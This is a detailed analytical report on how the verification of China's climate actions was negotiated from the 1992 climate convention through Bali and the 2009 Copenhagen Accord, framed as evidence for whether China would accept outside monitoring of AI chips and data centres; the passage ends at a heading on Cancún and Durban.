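# China and the international verification of its climate actions, from Copenhagen to the Paris rulebook, and what it predicts for compute monitoring

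## What does verifying a country's climate action mean, and what did China owe before 2009?

Governments that join a climate treaty agree to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, or at least to report them, and the other members need a way to check the reports. Verification rules set who examines a country's figures, how often, and with how much access to the country. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2007, and much of the argument over these rules has been about China. At the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, China refused to let international bodies verify the climate actions it paid for itself. In 2018 it accepted the same reporting and review rules as every other member of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which allow looser terms for developing countries that judge they need them. That history offers evidence on whether Beijing would let outsiders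 monitor its advanced AI chips and the data centres that house them.

### Measuring, reporting, verifying

Negotiators call the subject MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. A coal-fired power station illustrates how these three tasks differ.

Measurement comes first, and usually nobody weighs the gas in the chimney. Someone calculates it from the fuel: tonnes of coal burned, times the share of that coal which is carbon, times 44/12, because a carbon atom has a mass of 12 and the carbon dioxide molecule it ends up in has a mass of 44. Take an imaginary plant that burns a million tonnes of coal a year, 60% of it carbon, and assume that all the carbon burns:

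1,000,000 × 0.60 × 44/12 = 2,200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

If the coal is really 54% carbon, the estimate drops to 1,980,000 tonnes, though the plant's actual emissions are the same. The estimate is only as accurate as its two inputs, which normally come from the country's own companies and officials. *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement* (Breidenich and Bodansky, 2009) describes this method as measurement by indirect indicators and calls inputs such as fuel burned or miles driven "activity data".

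Reporting means publishing the result in a form that others can use. A government adds up emissions and removals across power stations, steelworks, cars, rice paddies and forests, and lists them by gas, sector and year in a national greenhouse gas inventory. In practice, statisticians often start from national fuel totals and the average carbon content of fuels, so an error in either affects the whole inventory. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes standard methods that let readers compare countries' figures.

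Verification means that someone independent checks the report. For the power station, a checker could redo the multiplication, compare the national coal total with the International Energy Agency's figure, ask for the laboratory tests behind the 60%, or visit the plant and look at the weighbridge. Each step is a stronger check than the one before and needs more cooperation from the country.

Breidenich and Bodansky distinguish verification from review and compliance rulings. Review can include a political judgement about whether a country is doing enough, and a compliance ruling is a legal finding on whether it has kept its obligations. Verification in the strict sense only establishes facts, so a checker can confirm the 2.2 million tonnes without judging whether that is too much. Governments do not always trust verification to stay separate from these judgements.

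A policy's effect on emissions is harder to verify than the emissions themselves. Suppose a government closes a power plant and credits its climate policy with saving 2.2 million tonnes a year. An inspector can confirm that the plant is shut, but whether the policy reduced emissions depends on what replaced the plant's electricity and whether the plant would have closed anyway. Similarly, Breidenich and Bodansky note that an inspector can confirm that a fuel-efficiency standard exists and that emissions from cars fell, but not how much of the fall the standard caused.

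Outside verification of any kind was also rare in environmental law. Even the Montreal Protocol, the successful 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, had no regular process for checking national reports. States expected inspectors in arms control, but few environmental treaties required any country to accept the kind of international verification demanded of China for its climate policies. By 2009, however, the climate treaty already required such verification of rich countries.

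### The division of 1992

That treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments concluded in May 1992 and which took effect in March 1994. Its Annex I lists the developed countries and the former communist economies that were then moving to markets. All other members, including China, are "non-Annex I" countries. The convention never defines "developed" or "developing", as the Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009) pointed out, so the list is the only legal boundary between the two groups. A non-Annex I country could grow rich or become the world's largest emitter without changing groups.

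The list is based on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all countries must act on climate change but developed countries must do more. According to Lin and Buhi's *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (2010), governments adopted it, among other principles, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1990. Article 3 of the treaty (United Nations, 1992) gives it as the reason why developed countries "should take the lead". The preamble justifies the principle on the grounds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per person in developing countries were still low.

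Two clauses of Article 4 tie the principle to funding. The first requires developed countries to pay the "agreed full costs" that developing countries incur in preparing their reports. Under the second, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the money and technology they promised. The later quarrel grew out of this condition.

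Article 12 of the UNFCCC (*Full Text of the Convention*) obliges every member to submit a national inventory, though only "to the extent its capacities permit". Annex I countries had six months to file a first report. The others had three years, counted either from the treaty's entry into force for them or from the arrival of funding. The convention provides for review of developed countries' reports but not of other countries' reports, according to *Interpretation of the Transparency Rules under the Paris Agreement* (2020) by Ding, Gao and colleagues, who work at the Chinese government's climate strategy centre. They describe this first phase as a strict division between developed and developing countries, which gave way by stages to the common rules of 2018.

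The 1997 Kyoto Protocol widened the gap. It set binding emission targets for Annex I countries alone, and targets need reliable figures, so their reporting rules grew stricter. The United States signed but never ratified, and President George W. Bush gave the absence of commitments for countries like China as one of his reasons. By April 2009, when Breidenich and Bodansky compared the two sets of rules, they looked like this:

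| | Annex I countries | Non-Annex I countries, including China |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Occasional, inside a broader "national communication" |
| Years covered | Every year back to 1990 | One year |
| Standard UN methods | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Gases | All major sources and sinks | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide; others optional |
| Documentation | Detailed report on methods and data | Encouraged |
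| Outside check | Expert review every year, with a visit to the country at least every five years | None |

China filed its first national communication in 2004 and its second in 2012, according to Ding and colleagues. The first contained an emissions inventory for 1994. When governments met at Copenhagen at the end of 2009, this was still the only official inventory for the world's largest emitter. It was fifteen years out of date, and no international expert had reviewed it. China had not broken any rule, since its three-year deadline could run from the arrival of funding. Much of the developing world was no further ahead. By April 2009, 134 of the 150 non-Annex I countries had filed a first report, and only three had gone beyond it.

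Limited capacity certainly explains part of this. Breidenich and Bodansky blame a system that funded each report as it came due, which made it hard for a ministry to keep a permanent team of inventory staff. But capacity does not explain why developing countries resisted having anyone examine the reports they did file. In December 2007 the G-77 and China, the negotiating bloc of some 130 developing countries, again refused to discuss the information in non-Annex I reports, and the meeting shelved the item, as earlier ones had. The United States wanted an existing group of experts to examine the reports, and Brazil, speaking for the bloc, opposed that too. IISD, a Canadian institute whose reporters sit in on the talks, records both refusals in its *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007). The Congressional Research Service singled out China among the countries that had resisted rules for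 regular reporting.

### One sentence at Bali

Both refusals came at the conference in Bali, Indonesia, which adopted the Bali Action Plan and its two-year timetable for reaching a global agreement at Copenhagen. Under paragraph 1(b)(i) of the plan, developed countries' commitments or actions would be "measurable, reportable and verifiable". Paragraph 1(b)(ii) applied the same three words to developing countries' actions for the first time.

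Negotiators in Bali fought over where in the sentence the words "measurable" and "reportable" should go. *Final hours of drama that led to the Bali decision*, by Jhamtani and Raman, is an eyewitness account of the last night and day from the campaigning side. A late draft opened with "Measurable and reportable nationally appropriate mitigation actions" by developing countries ("mitigation" is the treaty word for cutting emissions or slowing their growth), so the adjectives applied only to the actions. The G-77 and China proposed naming the actions first, then the technology, financing and capacity-building that would support them, and ending with "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". In that position the phrase can also apply to the foreign support. The late draft had not included the word "verifiable".

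The conference ran a day over. When the chair tried to adopt the text while ministers were still discussing the paragraph elsewhere, China objected on procedure, accused the UN secretariat of doing this deliberately and demanded an apology. The head of the secretariat, Yvo de Boer, said he had not known about the parallel meeting and left the hall in tears. India formally proposed moving the three words to the end. The United States rejected the change and the hall booed. After a delegate from Papua New Guinea told the Americans to lead or get out of the way, the United States gave in.

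South Africa's delegate told the conference that developing countries had never before offered to do anything in a measurable, reportable and verifiable way. That was true, and the offer was a real concession, but exactly what they had conceded was unclear because the sentence leaves two things open.

Most governments came to accept that "measurable, reportable and verifiable" applies to developed countries' support as well as developing countries' actions. A negotiating document that the UNFCCC (2009) circulated listed both, then required "all of the above in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". Developing countries had good grounds for wanting this, since nobody was tracking the money properly. OECD/IEA (2009) analysts found the information on climate finance incomplete, and Breidenich and Bodansky found no common standard for deciding which aid was "new and additional", as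 the convention requires it to be.

The other question is whether the words cover actions that receive no foreign support. Here the grammar is ambiguous. "Supported and enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building" may describe developing countries' actions in general, on the assumption that help will come, or only the actions that do get help.

South Centre's *A Development-Oriented Approach in Making “Measurable, Reportable and Verifiable” Operational* (2009), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, took the narrow reading a long way. It excluded from the paragraph any measures that a developing country pays for itself, that another developing country pays for, or that rich countries fund through unverified channels. It also held that the support has to come first, and put the sum at no less than $557 billion a year. The paper did not bind the organisation's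 member governments, but it sets out the legal logic clearly. By that logic, if Beijing closes the imaginary coal plant with a foreign grant, outsiders may check both the closure and the grant, but they may not check a closure that Beijing pays for itself.

The United States read the same text, and the convention behind it, the opposite way. It held that MRV was already a duty of all members, and it proposed annual reports from everyone except the least developed countries, independent expert reviews, and public sessions in which governments would examine one another. The American reading is more convincing on reporting, because Article 12 covers every country regardless of who pays. On verification, the narrow reading is stronger than it first looks, because before Bali no text gave outsiders a right to check a developing country's actions, and the one new sentence mentions those actions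 together with foreign support. China was going to pay for most of its own measures, so it had good reason to keep the narrow reading, and it took that position to Copenhagen.

### Four levels of access

Arguments about verification go wrong when the word covers everything from an exchange of letters to an on-site inspection. This report therefore ranks checks by how much a state must agree to before they can happen. The ranking below is the report's own, not one from a treaty, and later sections use it throughout.

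1. Self-report. The government publishes its figures, and nobody else has a formal right to examine them.
2. Expert review from afar. Specialists read the report, redo the calculations, compare the data with other sources and send questions, all without entering the country.
3. Open questioning by governments. Other states put questions to the country in a session where everyone hears the answers. The World Trade Organization does this with trade policy, and in 2009 it examined the four largest traders every two years and smaller ones less often.
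4. On-site access. Outsiders go and look. At the mild end they visit a statistics office and read its files, which is roughly what the five-yearly climate visits to Annex I countries involved. At the other end, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear facilities.

Open questioning ranks above expert review because rival governments ask the questions in public, whereas experts work to a technical brief. One could argue for the opposite order, since experts dig deeper. A state also doesn't have to accept the levels in order, and may take questions in an open session but still refuse to admit a reviewer. In 2009 Annex I countries accepted the second level every year and the mild form of the fourth every few years, while China accepted the first and had used it once.

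Remote measurement, which means estimating what a country does from satellites, air samples or trade data, differs from all four because it does not need that country's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it for arms control, using satellites, radars and seismic sensors. In Europe, a programme that monitors air pollution drifting across borders had by 2009 become a check on the emissions figures that governments reported.

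## What did China refuse at Copenhagen, and why?

On 26 November 2009, eleven days before the Copenhagen conference opened, China announced that it would cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of gross domestic product (GDP), by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. The next day Yu Qingtai, China's climate change ambassador, told reporters that China would accept international verification of actions it took with foreign support, but not of those it funded itself. He assumed that "only a very small proportion" of the measures would be open to verification, according to Graham-Harrison and Stanway, in *China says no emissions checks without foreign funds*.

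China refused foreign verification of its climate target, but it did not refuse to measure its emissions or publish the results. Xie Zhenhua, the senior planning official who ran climate policy, told reporters that the target was voluntary but binding at home, and Eco-Business' *China climate goal faces test of trust* summed up the message as "trust us". He also ruled out foreign verification, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The vice foreign minister, He Yafei, promised a domestic system to monitor and verify the results, according to CCTV (2009), the state broadcaster. On the four levels of access, China offered a better self-report and refused everything above it, except for projects that foreigners paid for.

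Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, then said he could not envision US public money going to China. He Yafei called this "extremely irresponsible" (Mail & Guardian, *China says US envoy ‘irresponsible’ on climate aid*, 2009), though he also said that China was asking on behalf of other developing countries, not for itself. Under Yu's rule, only foreign money gave foreigners a right to check, so by declining to provide any, the United States made that exception smaller.

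The target itself is harder to verify than a simple emissions limit, because a checker needs a figure for GDP as well. Suppose the Chinese economy grows by 8% a year, about the rate Beijing was reporting. By 2020 it would be 3.17 times its 2005 size, and emissions would be:

3.17 × 0.55 = 1.74 times the 2005 level, with a 45% cut in intensity

3.17 × 0.60 = 1.90 times the 2005 level, with a 40% cut

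China could keep its pledge while its emissions rose by 74 to 90%. If statisticians overstated 2020 GDP by a tenth, measured emissions per unit of GDP would be 9% lower without any change in the coal burned. Anyone checking the pledge properly would have to examine China's national accounts as well as its energy data.

The pledge largely continued an existing trend. Premier Wen Jiabao told the conference that China's carbon intensity had already fallen by 46% between 1990 and 2005 (Wen 2009, *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation To Advance the Historical Process*). But Zou Ji, a Renmin University specialist who had recently left China's negotiating team, thought the pledged cut would be much harder than the earlier one, and that China would struggle to reach 40% without foreign help.

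### What Washington asked for

On the morning of 17 December, with two days of the conference left, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would work with other countries towards raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, provided that all major economies were fully transparent about their climate actions. She called a refusal even to commit to transparency "kind of a dealbreaker" (Clinton, 2009, *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). When a reporter asked what standard China would have to meet, she declined to prescribe one.

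The condition was aimed at China, but the money was for other countries. If the deal failed, countries like Bangladesh and the Maldives would lose the money and have strong reason to press Beijing. John Lee, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, admired this as a "clever trap" in his *Foreign Policy* article *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*. Lee and Johnston (2010), in *The Copenhagen Challenge*, also considered it a trap but disliked it. According to India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, President Barack Obama kept telling the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get nothing unless China, India, Brazil and South Africa signed. Ramesh, whose own government was among the four, is the only source for those conversations. But Obama also made the threat publicly on 18 December, when he told the full conference that the finance would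 come "if—and only if" it formed part of a broader accord that included transparency.

It is hard to establish how much access the Americans wanted. Obama said verification measures "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty", but also that an accord without accountability would be "empty words on a page" (Obama (2009), in *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference*). Senator John Kerry said the demand was for an exchange of information, without inspectors. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) also ruled out factory inspections. Neither man was negotiating for the United States, but no American official publicly asked for more. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news organisation with a long record of covering China, reported both interviews in *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV* and concluded that neither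 side had clearly defined the oversight they were fighting about.

At Copenhagen, China refused expert review from afar and open questioning as well as visits by foreign inspectors. Either of the first two could have satisfied the public American demand. This matters for any lesson drawn from Copenhagen, because it is easy to remember China as refusing only what John Lee pictured, teams of foreign inspectors and statisticians roaming the country.

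Clinton's strongest point was that China had already agreed to the principle. Beijing Review (2009) records that both governments endorsed "full transparency" about climate measures and financial support in a joint statement that Obama and President Hu Jintao issued in Beijing in November. Clinton said that China was now backing away. But she didn't define transparency, which made the charge hard to prove, because a government can claim to be transparent once it publishes its figures, even if no one else may check them.

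The American demand for outside checks came largely from Congress. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. A treaty would need 67. Doniger said Congress had always wanted a firm number and international oversight from China, and the November target had supplied the number. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who favoured mandatory American limits, said senators felt "burned" by trade partners who had not complied with free trade agreements. He warned that without outside checks on China, opponents could argue that the bill would send American jobs abroad. The pressure therefore came from the bill's supporters as well as its opponents, and Obama could hardly drop the demand without losing votes he needed. The House bill also provided for charges on imports from countries without comparable limits, which Beijing saw as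 protectionism. Doniger thought these charges gave China a reason to be more transparent, because the bill exempted countries that were doing all they could.

### The last two days

Wen reached Copenhagen on the evening of 16 December. At his first meeting the next morning, he named verification as one of four issues blocking agreement, alongside finance, the long-term target and the choice of a basic text, according to Beijing Review (2010). He proposed to lock in what governments had already agreed and leave the rest for later. At noon, only hours after Clinton's announcement, he met leaders from the Maldives, Grenada, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Sudan for more than two hours and promised that China would never compete with them for climate money.

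In the afternoon He Yafei shifted China's position a little. According to *Last minute deal* (Flin, 2009), China would improve the information it reported and would consider dialogue and cooperation that was "not intrusive" and did not infringe its sovereignty. The NRDC welcomed this as an opening to some form of international review. A reporter who was at the press conference disagreed in Dialogue Earth's *Is there a “middle way” in Sino-American “transparency”?*, because He Yafei had repeated at the event that China would not accept international oversight of actions it paid for. Both readings are fair, since He Yafei had accepted that foreigners could discuss China's reports but not that they could check them. The offer came a few hours after Clinton's, but neither official linked the two, according to NRDC's *China Transparency Pledge Moves Copenhagen Talks Forward*.

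That evening Ramesh told the same reporter that the two sides agreed on about three-quarters of the issue. Developing countries would accept domestic checks and send the results to the UN. Rich countries also wanted "discussions" of those results, which China feared would turn to uncomfortable subjects, including human rights. Nobody else reports the three-quarters figure or the worry about human rights, and Ramesh added that it was only a worry.

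The episode that dominated the newspapers began on 17 December, when a small group of leaders met after a dinner given by the Queen of Denmark to work on a new text. Wen was not there, and Chinese officials say that nobody invited him. *Premier Wen's 60 hours in Copenhagen* (Zhao and Tian, 2009), by two correspondents from the state news agency Xinhua who travelled with him, gives the fullest version. As Chinese state media told it, Wen learned of the meeting by chance from another leader at the dinner, whose list of participants included China, although the Chinese delegation had received no notice. Wen gave a similar account at his annual press conference in March 2010, as Dialogue Earth's *Wen comments on Copenhagen* (2010) reported. These sources are not independent, but India's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, raised the matter at a press conference on 18 December, which gives the story some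 outside support.

On the morning of 18 December Obama met 17 other leaders, and He Yafei again sat in for Wen. Lin and Buhi, citing the *New York Times*, write that Wen twice sent officials to meetings with Obama that day. The second was Yu Qingtai, who ranked below He Yafei. A missing invitation to a meeting on the night of the dinner does not explain all of this. American officials took it as a snub, and Western papers reported that Wen was angry about verification. That is plausible, but it is an inference, and Wen gave a different reason. All sides agree that he stayed away and sent subordinates.

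Premier Wen Jiabao spoke first in the plenary session. He promised better domestic statistics, more openness and "international exchanges, dialogue and cooperation", and described China's emissions target as voluntary, unconditional and unconnected with any other country's. Obama answered that without accountability any agreement would be "empty words". The two men then met for 55 minutes. Xinhua's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009) describes the talk as frank and says that both showed some flexibility on verification, among other issues, while the White House reported only progress. Lee and Johnston, who name no witness, write that at a later encounter Xie Zhenhua lectured Obama angrily, pointing a finger, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate. In the evening Obama and Clinton walked in on a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders, and within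 hours the five countries had a text.

### Why China refused

Chinese officials publicly gave two reasons, the division of countries in the 1992 treaty and sovereignty. The evidence is strongest for the treaty reason. Yu's line between foreign-funded and self-funded actions matches exactly the narrow reading of the Bali sentence on verification that developing countries had defended for two years. The treaty reason also explains why China would let outsiders into foreign-funded projects, which a government that wanted only to keep them out or hide bad figures would have no reason to do. China had few such projects, though, so it gave up little by allowing this. On 16 December China joined India, Brazil and South Africa in insisting that their cuts were voluntary and closed to outside verification, which weakens any explanation that depends on something peculiar to China.

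Fear of binding limits helps explain why China pressed its legal argument. Under the Kyoto Protocol, as Lin and Buhi explain, Annex I countries' reports supply the evidence for a compliance committee, whose enforcement branch can impose consequences on a country that misses its target. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see regular outside review as the first part of such a system. China's conduct on other issues fits this explanation. Its delegate Su Wei objected to any peak year for developing countries' emissions, and China, India and Saudi Arabia had the deadline for a binding treaty removed from the text. In *When China said “no”*, a commentary for Dialogue Earth, the Chinese journalist Cao writes that Beijing wanted no language that might lead to a cap.

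Chinese officials most often gave sovereignty as their reason, and there is no reason to doubt that they meant it. China had long refused outside monitoring of other matters, including legal rights and disease outbreaks. But it accepted checks on projects that brought in foreign money, so sovereignty cannot have been an absolute bar. Equal treatment would not have been an insult either. E Magazine's *Chasing after China* asked how Americans would feel if China demanded that international inspectors verify their Environmental Protection Agency's data, but international experts already reviewed the United States' inventory every year because it was an Annex I country. China was therefore defending the right to be treated differently from the United States.

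The argument that weak statistics motivated China's refusal comes mainly from John Lee. He argued that Beijing knew its local officials were falsifying economic figures and feared that foreign experts would see how little control it had. He also described the panic Wen must have felt, but cited no inside source. The statistical problem was real, and Chinese experts admitted it. Zou Ji said he worried that officials were "padding" energy-efficiency figures and that local governments and businesses could distort carbon data as well. Lee's account of the motive is still a guess. It is a reasonable one, because an intensity target depends on GDP figures, and Lee considered China's the least reliable of any major economy. But India took the same position, which counts against weak statistics as the main cause.

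Distrust of UN panels is harder to assess as a motive. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries bought credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and a project qualified only if it would not have gone ahead without the credits. Early in December 2009, the UN body running the scheme suspended approvals for dozens of Chinese wind farms because it suspected that China had lowered its wind subsidies to make the farms appear to need the credits. China, which had earned more than $1 billion from the scheme and received almost half of all the credits issued, denied this. To Beijing, a panel that was supposed to check facts had begun to judge Chinese subsidy policy, which is what a government would fear from wider verification. But Yu had announced the refusal before the suspension, and Yu, He Yafei and Wen all gave other reasons for it. John Lee mentions the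 affair as a reason for rich countries to want checks, not as China's reason to refuse them.

Resentment of the American record shaped the tone of China's refusal, but it does not explain why China refused checks in particular. A country that suspects others of cheating might well want more verification. When Stern called Chinese cuts a core part of the negotiation, Yu told the Americans to do some "deep soul-searching". China had a good answer to American criticism. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, and its offer of a 17% cut from 2005 levels came to about 4% below 1990 levels, while developing countries were asking for 40%. Wen told the plenary that developed countries had produced 80% of all carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution and that many of them had since let their emissions rise. Anger at Clinton's finance condition is an even weaker explanation, because Yu had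 stated the refusal three weeks earlier and China softened it a few hours after she spoke.

### The quarrel over blame

The day after the conference ended in a three-page political accord, the British energy and climate secretary, Ed Miliband, wrote in the *Guardian* that China had tried to "hijack" it. The British writer Mark Lynas, who had attended some of the leaders' meetings as an adviser to the Maldives, then published his own account. He wrote that China's delegate insisted on removing even the rich countries' own target, an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, from the text. According to Lynas, German Chancellor Angela Merkel demanded to know why they could not mention their own targets, and the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, banged his microphone.

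China's opposition to the long-term targets is undisputed. Cao confirms it and gives the reasoning of a Chinese delegate, Lü Xuedu. The draft called for the world to halve its emissions from the 1990 level by 2050. World emissions in 1990 were 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the limit would be 10.5 billion, and China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005. At 8% growth, China would emit between 10.5 and 11.4 billion tonnes by 2020 while meeting its own intensity target. This also answers Merkel's question. Once governments fix a world total and the rich countries' share, subtraction gives a ceiling for everyone else. Striking out the 80% figure looked senseless to Lynas, but for Beijing it removed one of the two numbers needed to calculate a cap on China.

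The details of the scene, such as the microphone, come from Lynas. Lee and Johnston correctly object that he wasn't in the room when the United States and the four emerging countries settled the final deal. That limits what he can tell us about the deal, but it doesn't discredit his account of what he saw earlier.

The Foreign Ministry quickly dismissed Miliband's article as the work of "an individual British politician" trying to divide developing countries. Its spokesman Qin Gang denied that China had struck a private deal without consulting smaller states, and claimed it had communicated thoroughly with other developing countries (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesman Qin Gang Answers Questions about United Nations Climate Change*, 2009). That claim is hard to accept, because many delegations complained that the leaders had shut them out of the last stage. The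 Sudanese delegate who spoke for the developing countries' bloc denounced the result as the worst development in the history of climate negotiations. The complaint about being shut out applies equally to Obama, who negotiated the same text.

Cao defends China better by arguing that the conference would have fallen short even without Chinese obstruction. Congress was not ready for a binding agreement, and Obama could offer nothing beyond a House bill still waiting in the Senate. She still thought that China had no excuse for avoiding its responsibilities. Sweden's environment minister, Andreas Carlgren, who spoke for the European Union, blamed the United States and China equally, and the evidence supports him more than it supports Miliband. Ramesh went further and said that the Europeans and Americans had meant to announce a breakdown on the last day and blame the four emerging countries.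 Xinhua reported only that some countries were preparing statements in case of a breakdown, which any delegation might do when talks run past their deadline.

Most of this dispute was about targets and manners. The two sides had agreed on verification by the night of 18 December, and at 10:30 p.m. Obama told reporters that it was not going to be the problem. He said the agreed process would reveal much of what the United States needed to know, and satellites could monitor a good deal of the rest (White House's *The President's News Conference in Copenhagen, Denmark* (2009)).

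## What compromise did the BASIC countries reach, and what did it check?

The process Obama described to reporters that night came from a bargain with four governments that had formed a bloc only three weeks earlier. Ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China met in Beijing on 27 and 28 November 2009 and agreed to negotiate as a group, called BASIC after their initials. They settled on a common minimum position and warned that they might walk out of Copenhagen together if developed countries did not meet it. Yu Qingtai announced China's refusal on the first day of that meeting, so the other three joined knowing China's terms.

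The pact probably helped China most. If China alone had refused outside checks, it would have looked as if it had something to hide. A refusal by four countries, three of them democracies, was easier to present as a matter of principle.

### What each member wanted

China was the most opposed. Sergio Serra, Brazil's climate ambassador, said the Chinese were "very reluctant" to accept any international supervision or analysis, according to The Nation's *Obama's Copenhagen Deal*. Brazil also disliked the American wording, though Serra described its objection in mild terms.

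India had already made concessions before the conference. Ramesh, its environment minister, told parliament that India would report its self-funded actions internationally and accept full international verification of foreign-funded ones. Ramesh (2009) defended the final deal in the upper house on 22 December, arguing in *There Has Been A Shift* that India could even gain from outside analysis. India's power ministry already published the carbon dioxide emissions of every power station in the country, under a German-funded project, and this had not brought in foreign inspectors. He also recalled a 1990 American report that put methane from India's flooded rice fields at 38 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists measured between 2 and 6 million, and 4 million became the accepted figure, including in the United States.

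Ramesh told parliament that the whole argument had been about China, because other governments doubted Chinese numbers. He had a motive for saying this, since the opposition leader, Arun Jaitley, was accusing him of betraying India's interests. But Serra's account also puts Chinese resistance at the centre. Neither man mentions a separate South African demand.

### The evening of 18 December

Obama had already tried to settle the matter with Premier Wen Jiabao alone. At their first meeting, the Americans handed over draft language on transparency, and Obama suggested negotiators spend an hour on it. An unnamed official told reporters on the flight home that Chinese rhetoric had sounded good but Washington wanted more than an agreement to agree (White House, *Press Gaggle by a Senior Administration Official*, 2009). When Yu came to the next group session in Wen's place, Obama told his staff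 he wanted to deal with Wen directly.

At about 4 p.m. the Americans heard that Wen was at his hotel and that some of his staff and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, were at the airport. This was the closest BASIC came to its threatened walkout, although the official thought the leaders believed the conference was over. Obama then tried to meet the other three leaders without Wen. Brazil hesitated to come without India, and South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, pulled out when he learned that the others might not attend.

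The Chinese asked to move Wen's appointment with Obama from 6:15 to 7 p.m. Obama spent the extra time with European, Australian, Ethiopian and other leaders, who agreed that if BASIC held out, they would try to reach an agreement without it. When he went to meet Wen at 7, he found all four BASIC leaders in the room and sat down next to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

Beijing Review (2010) gives the Chinese explanation for the gathering. Wen had told his delegation that a binding agreement was out of reach but that nobody wanted the blame for failure, and he arranged to see the other three leaders before he saw Obama. Ramesh similarly told parliament that the four had decided not to be the ones held responsible. The American official believed that the threat of a deal without them also brought the BASIC leaders back, but this is a guess, because nothing shows that they knew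 of the threat.

The five leaders negotiated for about an hour and twenty minutes, and the hardest question was what to call the checking. Serra remembered Obama proposing "examination and assessment", which Chinese officials rejected. Ramesh described a longer dispute, in which the United States first wanted "scrutiny", "review" or "verification" and BASIC resisted for almost 36 hours. That dates the start of the argument to the morning of Clinton's finance offer. BASIC suggested "dialogue" or "discussion" instead. The Americans turned down "dialogue", which He Yafei had offered in public on 17 December, and then proposed "assessment", which BASIC also refused. Arab News' *‘India’s interests not compromised’* (2009) quotes Ramesh giving the same four American words at a press conference. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian campaign group, also lists them, and adds that Washington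 wanted the checking to cover actions that developing countries paid for themselves.

The leaders settled on "international consultations and analysis", or ICA. The terms the Americans proposed all suggest that an outsider reaches a finding, either on the accuracy of the figures or on the country's performance. By contrast, a country takes part in a consultation, and an analysis can end without a verdict. But BASIC also gave something up, because "analysis" lets outsiders work on the data, which "dialogue" does not.

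Ramesh admitted that he had moved from "information" to "consultations and analysis", but he reassured parliament that India already held consultations every year with the International Monetary Fund and took part in others at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Obama also used the WTO comparison, though in the White House transcript he describes the WTO as "examining" progress, which was close to the word he had just given up. His example was a government that claims to have cut emissions by tightening mileage standards for cars. Others could look at whether the standards were really in effect, which is easier to establish than how much they cut emissions.

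Each side could therefore interpret the wording in its own way. Obama's adviser David Axelrod claimed that the deal would hold China and India accountable, and Ramesh dismissed this as spin for Congress. When a reporter asked Serra what the phrase meant, he shrugged and said that a panel would decide. Ramesh said that the members of the climate convention, 194 by his count, would write the guidelines. Because they work by consensus, China could block any definition it opposed, and that mattered more to Beijing than any particular word.

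### The Accord, clause by clause

The resulting text, the Copenhagen Accord, had little legal force. Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Bolivia refused to join the consensus, so the conference only "took note" of it. Two of the accord's paragraphs deal with checking.

Under paragraph 4, Annex I countries would submit emission targets for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and both their cuts and the money they gave to developing countries would be subject to international measurement, reporting and verification. The standard was "rigorous, robust and transparent" (University of Georgia School of Law, 2010). This gave developing countries the checks on the money that they had wanted since Bali.

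Paragraph 5 covers everyone else, and its clauses ask for quite different things.

- **Two-yearly reports.** Developing countries would report every two years, inventories included, under guidelines that the conference still had to adopt. The text, which the UNFCCC (2009) published, has no exception for large emitters. For China this was the most demanding clause, since its only official inventory was for 1994.
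- **Domestic checks.** Each country would measure, report and verify its own mitigation actions and put the results in the two-yearly report. Paragraph 5 set no standard for these checks.
- **Consultations and analysis.** Countries would "communicate information" on how they were carrying out their actions, "with provisions for" ICA. On a close reading, outsiders could analyse the information a government had supplied, and had no right to look at the actions themselves.
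- **Sovereignty.** ICA would take place under "clearly defined guidelines that will ensure that national sovereignty is respected". This protected China twice, because ICA could not start until the guidelines existed, and any intrusive proposal would break the Accord's own terms. Ramesh said that BASIC had insisted on the clause.
- **Supported actions.** Actions that sought foreign help would go into a registry, and those that received it would face international verification under the conference's guidelines.

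Side by side, the three kinds of action look like this:

| Action | Who checks it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I countries' cuts and finance | International reviewers | "Rigorous, robust and transparent" |
| Developing countries' actions with foreign support | The country, then international verification | Guidelines of the conference |
| Developing countries' self-funded actions | The country, then ICA | Guidelines that respect sovereignty |

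The division between the second and third rows is the one Yu drew on 27 November. Ramesh told the Indian Parliament that BASIC ministers met again in New Delhi on 23 and 24 January 2010. The group treated the Accord as a political understanding without legal force. A few days later, China submitted its carbon-intensity target under the heading "autonomous domestic mitigation actions". The word "autonomous" kept the target in the self-funded category.

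### How Cancún and Durban turned a phrase into a procedure

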